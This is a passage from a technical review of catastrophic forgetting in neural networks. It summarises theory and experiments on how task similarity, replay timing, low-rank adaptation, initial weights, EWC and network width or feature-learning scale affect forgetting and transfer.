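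Replacing $\rho_1$ with $\rho_2$ gives the equation for $U_k$. This overlap changes even before the second task begins, because as the student moves towards the first teacher, it also moves towards any teacher that resembles the first. The squared length of $x$ is close to $D$, so the squared step is too large to ignore and adds a term proportional to $\eta^2$ to the equation for $Q$. The head weights follow a similar equation.

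The average on the right involves only $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$, $\rho_1$ and the head weights. The overlaps determine the distribution of the first three, so the current order parameters determine their own rates of change. The equations therefore close without tracking the individual weights. This requires a new example at every step, so that $x$ is independent of the current weights. If the student saw the same example twice, its weights would already have adapted to it, and $\lambda_k$ would no longer have the simple normal distribution.

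Lee and colleagues extended to two teachers the equations that physicists had derived in the 1990s for a single teacher. At $D=10{,}000$, the order parameters and errors in a single simulated run agreed with the theory to within about $1/\sqrt D$, or 0.01.

### Forgetting and transfer after the switch

In the main experiment, the student trained on the first teacher for a million steps, which brought its error close to zero, and then switched to the second. Lee and colleagues define transfer as how much the error on the second task has fallen since the switch.

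With perpendicular teachers, the student forgot nothing at first and then began to lose accuracy. With identical features, it forgot quickly, then recovered, and its error levelled off at a fairly low value. Forgetting was largest at intermediate values of $V$, as in the image classifiers. The curve of forgetting against $V$ changed shape as training continued, so the similarity that causes the most forgetting depends partly on when the experimenter measures forgetting.

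A student with exactly the right features can still forget, because its new head starts with random weights. The predictions are wrong at first, and gradient descent corrects them by changing the features as well as the head. Ramasesh and colleagues found evidence for this effect in image networks. Training only the new head for up to five epochs, before training the rest of the network, reduced forgetting in all three types of network without noticeably harming the second task.

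Early in training on the second task, transfer improved steadily with the similarity between the teachers. Every student's error then reached a plateau, and only students with nearly perpendicular teachers escaped it and learned the task almost perfectly. The others were still stuck at the end of the run, although the same student starting from random weights would have learned the second teacher without trouble. Lee and colleagues think the starting weights explain the difference, because weights that have converged on a perpendicular teacher are effectively random with respect to the new teacher, while weights that have converged on a similar teacher are not.

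This also shows a weakness in the measure of transfer. A student whose error has fallen since the switch has positive transfer, but it can still do worse than a student that never learned the first task.

Some of these results depend on the set-up. If the switch came before the student had learned the first task well, the most similar teachers no longer caused the fastest initial forgetting, and the student improved on both tasks for a while. With rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the peak in forgetting appeared soon after the switch but was gone after 50,000 steps on the second task, when forgetting fell as similarity rose.

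### Changing features and readouts separately

$V$ compares only the teachers' features, but tasks can also differ in their readouts, which determine how those features are used. For example, telling odd digits from even ones and telling digits up to 4 from larger ones could use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could share a readout.

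A teacher with one hidden unit has hardly any readout to vary, so Lee and colleagues ran a second study with 250 hidden units per teacher, 1,000 in the student and 15 input coordinates. They scaled the outputs so that features still change during training when the network is infinitely wide. In that limit, a partial differential equation describes the distribution of the student's weights, but it is hard to analyse, so the results come from simulations averaged over 50 random starts.

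They measured forgetting in three ways, and each ranked the tasks differently:

| Measure | Least forgetting | Most forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rate | Different readouts | Similar readouts |
| Maximum at any time | Unrelated features, identical readouts | Features and readouts both very similar, but not identical |
| End of training | Identical tasks | Moderate similarity overall |

Training on an identical second task can temporarily raise the student's error on the first task through the new head. A slightly different task can cause a large error that also mostly disappears. Very similar tasks therefore look dangerous if only the maximum error is reported, but fairly safe if the error is measured at the end of training. The error may still change if training continues. In one run with identical features, forgetting began again after about two million steps, when the error on the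 second task had fallen to the lowest level the student had reached on the first.

When either feature similarity or readout similarity was held fixed, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate value of the other. The initial rate of transfer depended roughly on the sum of the two similarities, so one could substitute for the other.

Readout similarity affected transfer even when the teachers had identical features and the student had a new random head. The factor $h_k$ in the update equation suggests why. If a hidden unit's readout weight is zero on the first task, training on that task doesn't change the unit's features. If the second task depends on that unit, its features then have to be learned from scratch. Consistent with this, the student's features moved further during the second task when the teachers' readouts were less similar.

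### Exact formulas for a linear student

*Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* uses a model without feature learning, which makes it possible to derive formulas that separate the two kinds of similarity. Each example starts from a low-dimensional hidden vector $s$ with independent normal entries. In task $t$, the input is $x=A_ts$ and the target is $B_ts$, where $A_t$ and $B_t$ are random matrices. The student is a single weight matrix trained to map $x$ to the target. Feature similarity $\rho_a$ is the correlation between corresponding entries of $A_1$ and $A_2$, and readout similarity $\rho_b$ is the same correlation for $B_1$ and $B_2$.

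If the input is much longer than $s$, the results follow in a few steps:

1. After task 1, the student's prediction for a new input is $\rho_aB_1s$, because the new input resembles the old one with correlation $\rho_a$.
2. The target is $B_2s$, so the residual is $(B_2-\rho_aB_1)s$.
3. On the scale where an untrained student has an error of 1, the mean square of this residual is $1-2\rho_a\rho_b+\rho_a^2$. Learning task 1 has therefore reduced the error on task 2 by $\rho_a(2\rho_b-\rho_a)$, which is Hiratani's measure of transfer.
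4. Training removes the residual, and a fraction $\rho_a$ of the correction also appears in the predictions for task 1.

Forgetting is therefore

$$\rho_a^2\,(1-2\rho_a\rho_b+\rho_a^2).$$

As in the linear example with two inputs, drift is an overlap multiplied by a residual. Some values show how unequal the two similarities are:

| Feature similarity | Readout similarity | Transfer | Forgetting |
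|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Learning a new task causes the most forgetting when its inputs are familiar but its targets are new. The student responds strongly to these inputs with the old answers, and correcting those answers damages its performance on the old task. New inputs with familiar targets cause little forgetting. Permuted MNIST is of this milder kind, which is one reason Hiratani recommends testing on a wider range of benchmarks.

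In this model, intermediate feature similarity causes the most forgetting only when the readouts are almost identical. When the readouts are identical ($\rho_b=1$), forgetting is $\rho_a^2(1-\rho_a)^2$, which peaks at $\rho_a=0.5$. This agrees with the result that Goldfarb and colleagues derived for highly overparameterised regression. When $\rho_b$ is below about 0.96, identical features ($\rho_a=1$) cause the most forgetting.

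Different readouts cause harm partly because both tasks share one output layer. A student with a single output layer cannot do both tasks when their inputs are identical and their targets differ. Lee and colleagues' student can, because it has a separate head for each task, so their simulations need not agree with Hiratani's formula. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that changing a teacher's output weights caused more forgetting than changing its input or hidden weights, and describes this as consistent with Lee and colleagues. The result fits Hiratani's formula well but fits only some of Lee and colleagues' measures, since similar readouts made the initial forgetting faster in their simulations.

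Hiratani tested the predictions on a version of Permuted MNIST in which the target was a random projection of the digit's four-bit binary code. Shuffling some of the pixels changed the features, and changing the projection changed the readout. When the pixels stayed the same and the projections were unrelated, a network with one hidden layer did worse than an untrained one on both transfer and retention. With shuffled pixels and the same projection, it retained the first task well but transferred almost nothing. When the readouts were similar, retention dipped at intermediate feature similarity, as predicted, but the dip disappeared after long training.

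One remedy is gating, which switches on a random fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs for each task. This replaces $\rho_a$ with $\alpha\rho_a$ in the formulas. In the table's first row, using a quarter of the inputs would cut forgetting from 0.84 to 0.04 and raise transfer from −0.32 to 0.04. But if both similarities were 0.8, the same gating would cut transfer from 0.64 to 0.28. Hiratani suggests testing the old gates on the new task first and making it more likely that they are kept if the error is low.

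A penalty based on the full Fisher information did better. It kept retention almost perfect without reducing transfer, except when the two tasks' features were nearly identical. The diagonal version that EWC uses was much less reliable in the linear model, but in the MNIST network it did almost as well as a layer-by-layer approximation, perhaps because few hidden units were active at once, which makes interactions between weights less important.

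In *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, Li and Hiratani (2025) extended the linear model to longer sequences of tasks. They recommend starting with the least typical task and ending with the most typical, while keeping neighbouring tasks dissimilar. Lin and colleagues' formula for linear regression also favours putting unusual tasks early.

### The best time to replay

Since a few equations describe the whole of training, researchers can calculate a training schedule instead of guessing one. Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco (2024), in *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory*, did this for replay. Their student first learns task 1 almost perfectly. It then trains for a fixed number of steps, $25D$ in the main example, each of which can use either task. The aim is to minimise the average of the final errors on the two tasks.

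There are too many possible sequences to try them all, so they use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a method from control theory. They guess a schedule and solve the training equations forwards in time. They then solve a second set of equations backwards to find how sensitive the final error is to each order parameter at each moment. They build a new schedule by choosing, at every moment, the task whose training step would reduce the final error most, and repeat the process until the schedule stops changing.

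The resulting schedule first trains only on the new task, then alternates between the two tasks once their errors are about equal. The exact order in the second phase hardly matters, but delaying replay does, since spreading the same amount of replay randomly over the whole of training gave a higher final error.

Replay also reversed the effect of similarity. Without it, the average error was highest at intermediate similarity, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment. With the best schedule, it was lowest there, near $V=0.3$. At low similarity, the first task helps little with the second, so the student has to spend longer on the new task and has less time for replay. At high similarity, the difficulty is in the heads. Once each hidden unit has copied one teacher, each head has to learn to use the right unit and ignore the other. The time this takes, in units of $D$ steps, is about

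$$\frac{3\pi}{\eta\,\big(\pi-6\arcsin(V/2)\big)} .$$

With $\eta=1$, this time is 4.2 at $V=0.3$, 7.2 at $V=0.6$ and 28 at $V=0.9$, which is longer than the 25 available. The reciprocal of this time is $\eta$ times the error from complete overwriting calculated earlier. Both the time and the error depend on how different the two units' outputs are. When the difference is small, confusing the units causes less error, but the confusion takes longer to correct.

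Mori and colleagues also let the learning rate vary. The best learning rate started high and fell sharply while training concentrated on the new task. During replay, it switched between two levels, one for each task. Optimising the learning rate together with the choice of task gave the lowest error of all the schedules they tried. When the student had to learn both tasks from scratch, mixing them randomly from the start was nearly optimal.

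They turned the replay schedule into a simple rule, which is to train on the new task until the errors on the two tasks are about equal and then mix in old examples. The rule needs only an estimate of the current error on each task. On pairs of Fashion-MNIST tasks, training without replay worked best when the second task was small, and replay from the start became competitive as that task grew. The rule did well across the whole range of sizes, and tests on CIFAR-10 also supported it.

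The theoretical schedule is less practical than the rule because it assumes an unlimited supply of fresh examples from the old task, which a continual learner usually doesn't have. It also might not be the best schedule, since Pontryagin's principle gives a necessary condition for optimality but not a sufficient one.

### Restricting the second task to a low-rank change

Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, adapted the equations to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models. After the first task, the input-to-hidden weights $W$ stay fixed and training adds a product of two small matrices:

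$$W+\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt L}\,BA .$$

The rank $L$ limits how many independent directions the change can use, $\gamma$ sets its scale, and the product starts at zero. Four extra sets of overlaps describe how the small matrices relate to the student and the teachers. In an example with five units per teacher, ten in the student, $L=5$ and $V=0.5$, the student forgot less than with ordinary training. It learned the second task more slowly at first but eventually did about as well.

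Increasing the rank improved transfer only until the added matrices could represent all the features of the second task. Forgetting continued to grow with rank beyond that point.

The advantage over ordinary training appeared only when the student had not yet specialised at the switch. In a specialised student, some hidden units each represent one teacher unit and the rest stay inactive. Interference peaked at intermediate similarity only in the unspecialised state. Freezing the hidden units that carried most of the first task and adapting only the others greatly reduced forgetting in both states, and the student could still learn the second task. Marchetta and colleagues found the same qualitative behaviour on a sequence of MNIST tasks with a shallow network and on Split CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18.

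## Why partly similar tasks can interfere most

A student with a separate head for each task, and enough hidden units for both teachers, can in principle learn the second task without forgetting the first, however similar the teachers are. In the 2021 simulations, plain training did not find this solution, and the student forgot most when the teachers were partly similar. In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) explain this peak by which hidden units the student uses for the new task. They propose that gradient descent re-uses a trained unit when the new task resembles the old one, activates an idle unit when it doesn't, and does some of both when the tasks are partly similar.

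### Two units and two teachers

In the simplest case, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. After the first task, one student unit has become a copy of the first teacher's unit. The other has weights close to zero, so it outputs almost nothing. Ideally, training on the second task would leave the first unit unchanged and turn the idle one into a copy of the second teacher's unit. Each task's output head would then use the matching unit, and the error on both tasks would be zero.

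What plain training does depends on $V$, the cosine of the angle between the teachers' feature weights:

- **Perpendicular teachers ($V=0$).** The trained unit moves slightly and then returns to where it was. The idle unit grows to full length and aligns with the second teacher. This is close to the ideal solution.
- **Identical teachers ($V=1$).** The trained unit moves away at first, then comes back. The idle unit stays mostly idle. The student forgets little in the end, because the old features were already right for the new task.
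- **Partly aligned teachers.** The trained unit turns part of the way towards the second teacher, and the idle unit supplies the rest. The first head still relies on the trained unit's old features, so the error on the first task rises.

Similarity seems to matter because it affects how quickly the new head's weights grow early in training. In the training equations, if the new head starts near zero, the trained unit's weight in that head initially grows at a rate proportional to $\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac V2$, the average product of the unit's output and the second teacher's output. This average is 0 for perpendicular teachers, 0.16 at $V=0.5$ and 0.33 for identical teachers. A unit's input weights move in proportion to its head weight, so the more similar the teachers are, the sooner the trained unit's features start to change. The idle unit outputs almost nothing, so its head weight hardly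 grows at first, whatever $V$ is.

Re-using a unit also causes less forgetting when the teachers are similar. The error from complete overwriting, calculated earlier, falls from 0.33 to 0 as $V$ goes from 0 to 1. If, for illustration, the student incurs a fraction $V$ of this error, forgetting is 0 at $V=0$, 0.06 at $V=0.25$, 0.09 at $V=0.5$, 0.07 at $V=0.75$ and 0 at $V=1$.

### Exact results and proxies

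Lee and colleagues solved the training equations for a student that switched teachers after 1.5 million steps. The resulting trajectories are exact in the limit of infinitely many inputs. Just after the switch, the trained unit's length changed faster when the teachers were more similar, and the idle unit grew faster when they were less similar. But fast early movement doesn't necessarily cause lasting forgetting, since the trained unit moved fastest at first when the teachers were identical, and then returned.

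The estimated harm from re-use is a proxy. It is the first-task error of a hypothetical student that re-uses the trained unit completely, calculated by combining the second teacher's features with that unit's weight in the first head. This error fell as the teachers became more similar. The hypothesis explains why forgetting might peak, but it has no formula for how much re-use happens at a given similarity, so it can't predict the similarity at which forgetting is worst.

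With real images there is no teacher to compare the units with, so the test is less direct. Lee and colleagues varied similarity by mixing old and new data, as in the earlier image experiments. A network with eight hidden units first learned to tell T-shirts from sandals in Fashion-MNIST. For the second task, they mixed in pullovers and trainers. They measured a unit's importance by how much the test error rose when they switched it off.

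One or two units dominated after the first task. The researchers multiplied each unit's importance to the first task by its importance to the second and added up the products. The total generally rose with the proportion of old data, as the hypothesis predicts. Individual runs varied a lot, but the whole distribution of 200 runs shifted upwards.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The total would also rise if the network used the same units but each became more important to the second task. And the experiment doesn't include very different tasks, because even the unmixed tasks both separate a top from a shoe.

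Marchetta and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared the effects of freezing different units during low-rank training. In a student with ten hidden units, freezing the five most important units, those with the largest weights in the first head, reduced forgetting most. Freezing five at random helped less. Freezing the five least important units caused more forgetting than low-rank training with none frozen, because all the changes then fell on the units the first task relied on most. The students had similar errors on the second task in every case. Freezing the most important units also greatly reduced the peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity, which supports the idea that changes to those units cause it.

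### What EWC and replay do to the peak

With separate heads, EWC restricts only the input-to-hidden weights, mainly those of the trained unit. This pushes the student to use the idle unit instead of reusing the trained one.

Lee and colleagues raised the strength of the EWC penalty from 0 to 10,000. Forgetting generally fell, but more similar teachers needed a stronger penalty, which fits the idea that similarity increases the tendency to re-use the trained unit. At the highest strength, the first-task error followed nearly the same curve for almost every value of $V$, as if each student were learning the second teacher with a fresh unit. The exception was identical teachers, where EWC made less difference because re-using the trained unit was already a good solution.

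The researchers also tested replay by mixing in single examples from the first teacher at regular intervals, from occasionally to as often as new examples. With the most frequent replay, students with perpendicular or identical teachers kept improving on the first task and did far better than students with EWC. But at intermediate similarity, replay did worse on the first task than EWC with a strength of 1,000. When EWC held the trained unit almost fixed, though, the error on the second task stopped improving.

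To test whether the old weights were part of the problem, the researchers replaced them all with new random ones at the switch and trained the student on both teachers together. Resetting the weights was worse than keeping them when the teachers were perpendicular or identical, but at intermediate similarity it gave lower errors on both tasks. The researchers call this effect catastrophic slowing, meaning that a student that has already learned one of two partly similar tasks takes longer to learn both than a student that has learned neither.

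Starting again only works if plenty of old data are available, since otherwise the student would lose the first task completely. The effect may also depend on when replay begins. Here it began at the switch, whereas Mori and colleagues' best schedule delayed it and gave the lowest average error at intermediate similarity. The two studies used different training lengths and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that partly similar tasks aren't always the hardest for replay.

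### Specialisation depends on the initial weights

The explanation assumes that the student has specialised, so that one unit has learned the first task and another is idle. Lee and colleagues found that this held across several activation functions, network sizes and noise levels, but warned that their hypothesis would probably fail without specialisation. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) changed the initial weights to produce students that don't specialise.

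Goldt and colleagues reported in 2019 that students with S-shaped activation functions specialise and students with rectified linear units do not. Jarvis and colleagues reversed both results by choosing suitable initial weights. To explain why, they studied a linear network with two hidden units and one output. Each unit forms a pathway with its input and output weights, and the two pathways compete to learn the same target.

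Suppose the inputs are independent with variance 1. Let $h$ be a unit's output weight and $a$ the size of its input weights in the direction that the target depends on. The pathway then contributes $ha$ to the output. If $e$ is the part of the target that the network has not yet learned, gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\frac{da}{dt}=h\,e,\qquad \frac{dh}{dt}=a\,e.$$

It follows that

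$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(h^2-a^2\big)=2h(a\,e)-2a(h\,e)=0.$$

The imbalance $\lambda=h^2-a^2$ between the two layers therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. (The paper's appendix defines it with the opposite sign.) It also affects how fast the pathway learns:

$$\frac{d(ha)}{dt}=(h^2+a^2)\,e=\sqrt{\lambda^2+4(ha)^2}\;e .$$

At the start, when $ha$ is close to zero, each pathway's contribution grows at a rate of about $|\lambda|e$. The pathway with the larger imbalance therefore learns faster, and as it learns, $e$ shrinks for both. Jarvis and colleagues say that the network specialises if the faster pathway finishes learning before the slower one has properly begun.

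If all the input weights start at zero, each pathway's contribution stays proportional to the square of its initial output weight. With initial output weights of 1 and 0.1, the pathways end up with 99% and 1% of the target. With 1 and 0.5, they end up with 80% and 20%, and with equal weights they share it equally. In this case, the split changes gradually as the initial output weights become more equal. In general, the race between pathways has no complete closed-form solution. The researchers located the boundary numerically, using a small threshold to decide when a pathway has begun to learn.

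They then tested nonlinear students with two hidden units and a teacher with one. They measured specialisation by an entropy, which is 0 if one unit does all the work and 0.69 if the units share it equally. How unequally the initial head weights were divided between the units mattered most, for both types of activation function. The overall size of the weights in each layer also mattered. (The paper's abstract credits high-entropy weights with favouring specialisation, but by this measure unequal weights have low entropy.)

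Jarvis and colleagues also found the effect beyond two-unit students, in a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. When the encoder started with smaller weights in its lower layers and larger weights in its top layer, the numbers corresponded more cleanly to separate properties of the image, and the reconstruction error was about the same.

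### One peak and two steady declines

Jarvis and colleagues trained two-unit students on pairs of one-unit teachers to find out how the initial weights affect forgetting. They varied how each head divided its initial weight between the student's units.

| First head at the start | Second head at the start | Forgetting as similarity increases |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on one unit | Small, equal weights | Rises, then falls |
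| All weight on one unit | Small, all on the same unit | Falls steadily |
| Equal weights | Large, all on one unit | Falls steadily |

In the first row, the student specialises on the first task and the new head doesn't favour either unit. The idle unit can therefore take on the second task when the teachers are dissimilar. In the other two rows, the new head starts with all its weight on a unit that has learned the first task, so the student re-uses that unit whatever the similarity. Forgetting then follows the cost of re-use, which falls steadily as the teachers become more alike. (The caption to these results describes the new head in the second row as symmetric, which conflicts with the settings listed beside the curves.)

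The second row shows that specialisation alone doesn't produce a peak. The initial weights of the new head also matter, and changing both heads produced a wide variety of curves.

Jarvis and colleagues also found both shapes on MNIST. They trained a network with one hidden layer on five digits and then on a second set of five, varying the overlap between the sets from no digits to all five. Forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity if the network specialised on the first task and the new head started with fairly equal weights. If the new head's weights were large and unequal, forgetting fell steadily as similarity increased. They describe these results as mainly qualitative.

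### EWC needs spare units

Specialisation also determines whether EWC works. At intermediate similarity, a specialised student reached low errors on both tasks with penalty strengths of 0.01 and 0.0001 (evidently on a different scale from the 2022 experiments). A student that had not specialised did not do well on both tasks at any of the four strengths tested. Strong penalties stopped it from learning the second task, and weak ones let it forget the first.

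EWC's importance scores explain the difference. The first task's output depends on a unit's input weights only through that unit's weight in the first head. If the head weight is zero, EWC gives the input weights no importance, so they can change freely to fit the second task. If two units contribute equally to the first task, EWC gives them equal importance and can't protect one while leaving the other free to change.

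A unit that is unused in the first task can still cause forgetting later. Jarvis and colleagues note that a unit can be unused because either its output or its head weight is near zero. Only a zero head weight keeps later changes to the unit from affecting the first task. Suppose an unused unit has near-zero output but a weight of 0.5 in the first head, and training on the second task turns it into a copy of a perpendicular teacher's unit. The error on the first task rises by $0.5^2/6$, or about 0.04, even if the unit fitted to the first task never changes.

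Marchetta and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment. They set half of the first head's weights to zero before training, so the student learned the first task mainly with the units connected to the other half. They then froze those units during the second task, and the student forgot nothing at any level of task similarity.

### When intermediate similarity is worst

Forgetting peaks at intermediate task similarity when training on an unrelated task leaves the old features mostly unchanged and a nearly identical task can reuse them as they are. If training overwrites the old features whatever the new task is, unrelated tasks cause the most forgetting. Specialised units can produce a peak at intermediate similarity, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

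Marchetta and colleagues found the peak in forgetting in students that had not specialised. Among specialised students that had improved equally on the second task, forgetting fell steadily as similarity increased. This appears to reverse the result of Jarvis and colleagues, and the initial weights explain much of the difference. The specialised students' new head started with a weight of $-1$ on each unit assigned to the first task and zero on the rest, which strongly favours re-use, as in the second row of the table.

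The peak in unspecialised students is harder to reconcile with the claim by Jarvis and colleagues that forgetting falls steadily without specialisation. But the unspecialised student in the table also had a large, unequal second head, so that comparison can't show whether the lack of specialisation or the second head removed the peak.

Models without specialised units can produce a peak too. In the linear examples of earlier sections, forgetting was an overlap multiplied by a residual, and it often peaked because the residual shrank as the overlap grew. Masip and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for features, which they treat as directions that can span many hidden units. In their simplified model, a feature moves during the new task in proportion to the average product of its activation and the network's error on that task. A feature that the new task never activates doesn't move, unless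 weight decay shrinks it. A feature moves furthest when the new task activates it strongly but requires it to push the output in the opposite direction from the old task. Tasks that share features but use them differently therefore interfere more than tasks with no features in common.

With more than two tasks, similarity can even increase average forgetting. Lin and colleagues give a linear example with four tasks, in which making the first two less similar reduces average forgetting. This happens in their model when each task has more than about 0.38 examples per weight. If the first two tasks conflict, the model learns the second less well, so it has less to forget later. Its final error on new data still rises, which is a reason to report that error alongside forgetting.

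Some experiments find no peak. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) kept the first of six tasks fixed and varied how many classes the last task shared with it. Forgetting rose steadily as the number of shared classes fell. However, shared classes also give the network more practice on part of the old task, and this replay could hide a peak that would appear if the later task contained only new classes. The MNIST experiment by Jarvis and colleagues measured similarity the same way and still found a peak for one choice of initial weights, so shared classes don't always remove it.

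## Wide networks that learn features

Initial weights affect which units a small student network re-uses. In networks with hundreds or thousands of units per layer, the output scale and the learning rate determine how much the features change. This complicates the question of whether wider networks forget less.

Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, trained networks of different widths without any method to reduce forgetting. They used Rotated MNIST, with five tasks rotated 22.5° apart, and Split CIFAR-100, with 20 tasks, and trained for five epochs on each task. The table compares the narrowest and widest networks. Learning accuracy is the accuracy on each task just after training on it, averaged over tasks.

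| | Forgetting (points) | Learning accuracy (%) | Final average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST, 32 units per layer | 36.9 | 95.5 | 65.9 |
| Rotated MNIST, 2,048 units per layer | 26.7 | 96.6 | 75.2 |
| Split CIFAR-100, standard width | 37.3 | 81.1 | 47.1 |
| Split CIFAR-100, eight times as wide | 29.4 | 87.5 | 59.7 |

Extra depth didn't reduce forgetting. On Split CIFAR-100, with about 3.6 million weights, forgetting was 29.4 points in a 10-layer network and 36.2 points in a thinner 28-layer network.

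Capacity alone can't explain such differences. Mirzadeh and colleagues construct two tasks on which a one-layer linear model forgets nothing, while a two-layer linear network can forget. Both models can represent exactly the same functions, but gradient descent takes a different route through their weights. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that wide networks forget less because their gradients are sparser and closer to perpendicular across tasks, and because training is lazier. In their measurements, the weights of wider networks moved less relative to their size.

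But laziness alone doesn't prevent forgetting. As a lazy network widens, the kernel between an old and a new image settles at a fixed value, which is generally not zero if the tasks share a head. Forgetting then levels off at the value the fixed-kernel formula gives. If the tasks have separate heads with independent random weights, the cross-task kernel averages out towards zero as the network widens, because a hidden weight's gradient is proportional to the head weights above it.

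### When the benefit of width disappears

Ramasesh and colleagues trained their image networks, in which width hardly mattered, for 30 epochs per task, long enough to fit the training data perfectly.

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested whether training length explains the disagreement. On Rotated MNIST, wider two-layer networks forgot less, and the relative change in their weights approached zero as width increased. Wider WideResNets, the kind of image network in the table, also forgot less when trained for a few epochs per task, but this benefit disappeared when they were trained to convergence. Their weights still changed a lot, even at widths beyond those in common use.

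Wenger and colleagues attribute most of the apparent benefit of width in briefly trained networks to lower learning accuracy, which leaves less to forget. Lower accuracy can't explain the results in the table, where learning accuracy rose with width. Their other explanation, that practical networks trained to convergence are not in the kernel regime, fits both sets of results.

They also tested how stable the Jacobian is, using a condition from a theorem about wide networks that guarantees fast training with a particular second-order method. A two-layer network with only 16 training examples still failed the condition at a width of ten million, far wider than any network in practical use, and the WideResNets missed the threshold by many orders of magnitude. The condition is sufficient for fast training but not necessary for lazy training, so a fixed kernel might still predict forgetting well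 in networks that fail it.

### How scaling controls feature learning

Width makes a network lazy only under some scalings of its outputs and learning rate. Take a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\phi\big(h_i(x)\big),$$

where $h_i$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, $\phi$ is the activation function and $\gamma$ is a scale factor.

Suppose first that $\gamma=1$. The units' initial contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is of order 1. Training makes coordinated changes that add up, so each unit has to change by only about $1/\sqrt N$ to change the output by 1, or a hundredth if there are 10,000 units. The network is lazy because its features barely move.

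Increasing $\gamma$ makes the features move more. Dividing the output by $\gamma$ also divides its gradient by $\gamma$. A training step changes the output by roughly the learning rate times the squared gradient, so the learning rate has to grow by a factor of $\gamma^2$ to keep the output changing at the same speed. The weights then move $\gamma^2/\gamma=\gamma$ times as far, and the features move by about $\gamma/\sqrt N$.

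| Scaling | $\gamma$ | Learning rate | Feature movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent | $1$ | $\eta_0$ | $1/\sqrt N$ |
| Mean-field, or maximal update | $\gamma_0\sqrt N$ | $\eta_0\gamma_0^2N$ | $\gamma_0$ |

Under mean-field scaling, $\gamma_0$ controls feature learning and the width $N$ doesn't affect it. *The Importance of Being Lazy* uses this to vary width and feature learning independently. The paper normalises mean-field and neural tangent scaling to agree at a width of 64 when $\gamma_0=1$, so a network of width $N$ under neural tangent scaling is the same as a mean-field network of that width with $\gamma_0=\sqrt{64/N}$. Under neural tangent scaling, widening a network from 64 to 4,096 units is equivalent to reducing $\gamma_0$ from 1 to 0.125, so an experiment that varies only the width also varies feature learning.

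The main experiment used a small ResNet with separate heads, trained for five epochs on each of the five two-class tasks in Split CIFAR-10. Wider networks forgot less under neural tangent scaling, which the researchers say is equivalent to the default in the PyTorch library. Under mean-field scaling with $\gamma_0=1$, wider networks forgot as much as narrower ones.

Longer training also increased feature movement and forgetting under neural tangent scaling, and reduced the benefit of width. Width reduces forgetting mainly by reducing feature learning, but the features still move if training is long enough. This explains why five-epoch experiments and experiments run to convergence gave different results.

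### The best amount of feature learning

At a width of 4,096, the researchers varied $\gamma_0$ and measured how much each layer's representation of a task's images changed during later training. The representations changed very little up to a $\gamma_0$ of roughly 0.1, then changed much more. Forgetting followed almost the same curve, and it was strongly correlated with the change in representations across widths and values of $\gamma_0$. Wider networks forgot less only below the transition.

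More feature learning always lowered the test error when the network trained on all the classes together, but when it trained on the tasks in sequence, the final error was lowest at a $\gamma_0$ of about 0.1. Raising $\gamma_0$ from near zero to 0.1 made each task much easier to learn and caused little extra forgetting. Beyond that, learning improved only slightly and forgetting rose sharply.

The best value of $\gamma_0$ was about the same at every width tested. It was also about 0.1 for a two-layer network on Permuted MNIST, both at finite widths and in a calculation for infinite width. A practitioner could therefore tune $\gamma_0$ on a small network and use the same value for a larger one, at least for these small benchmarks.

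The infinite-width calculation uses dynamical mean-field theory. As $N$ grows, each hidden unit behaves like an independent draw from one random process, which depends on the other units only through averages, such as the kernel, that stop being random. The equations can be solved numerically even when the features change, but the computing time grows with the cube of both the number of examples and the number of tasks. The researchers therefore used only 30 images, three per digit. For four tasks, the calculated losses and kernels closely matched those of a real network with 4,096 units.

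The experiments may not fully separate the effect of feature learning from that of the learning rate. The learning rate under mean-field scaling is proportional to $\gamma_0^2$, so it is 100 times as high at $\gamma_0=1$ as at 0.1. The researchers cite evidence that this rule suits lazy training but sets the rate too high in the feature-learning regime, which they suggest might cause the sharp transition. Large learning rates also increase forgetting for reasons other than feature learning. Repeating the experiment with the best learning rate for each $\gamma_0$ would show how much of the effect remains.

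The paper measures forgetting by the relative fall in accuracy. A fall from 100% to 80% counts as 20%, while a fall from 40% to 30% counts as 25%. Using the relative fall makes it easier to compare networks that learned the tasks to different levels. But the measure doesn't correct for guessing. A two-class task that falls from 90% to chance scores 44%, and a 40-class task that falls from 50% to chance scores 95%, so the measure is less useful for comparing benchmarks with different numbers of classes.

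### Similar tasks allow more feature learning

The researchers next changed how similar the tasks were. On Permuted MNIST, they shuffled only a central square of each image and defined similarity as the fraction of pixels left in place. At the same $\gamma_0$, more similar tasks caused less feature movement. The transition moved to a higher $\gamma_0$, and so did the best value, which approached 1 as the tasks became nearly identical. (The paper's list of contributions states this relationship backwards.)

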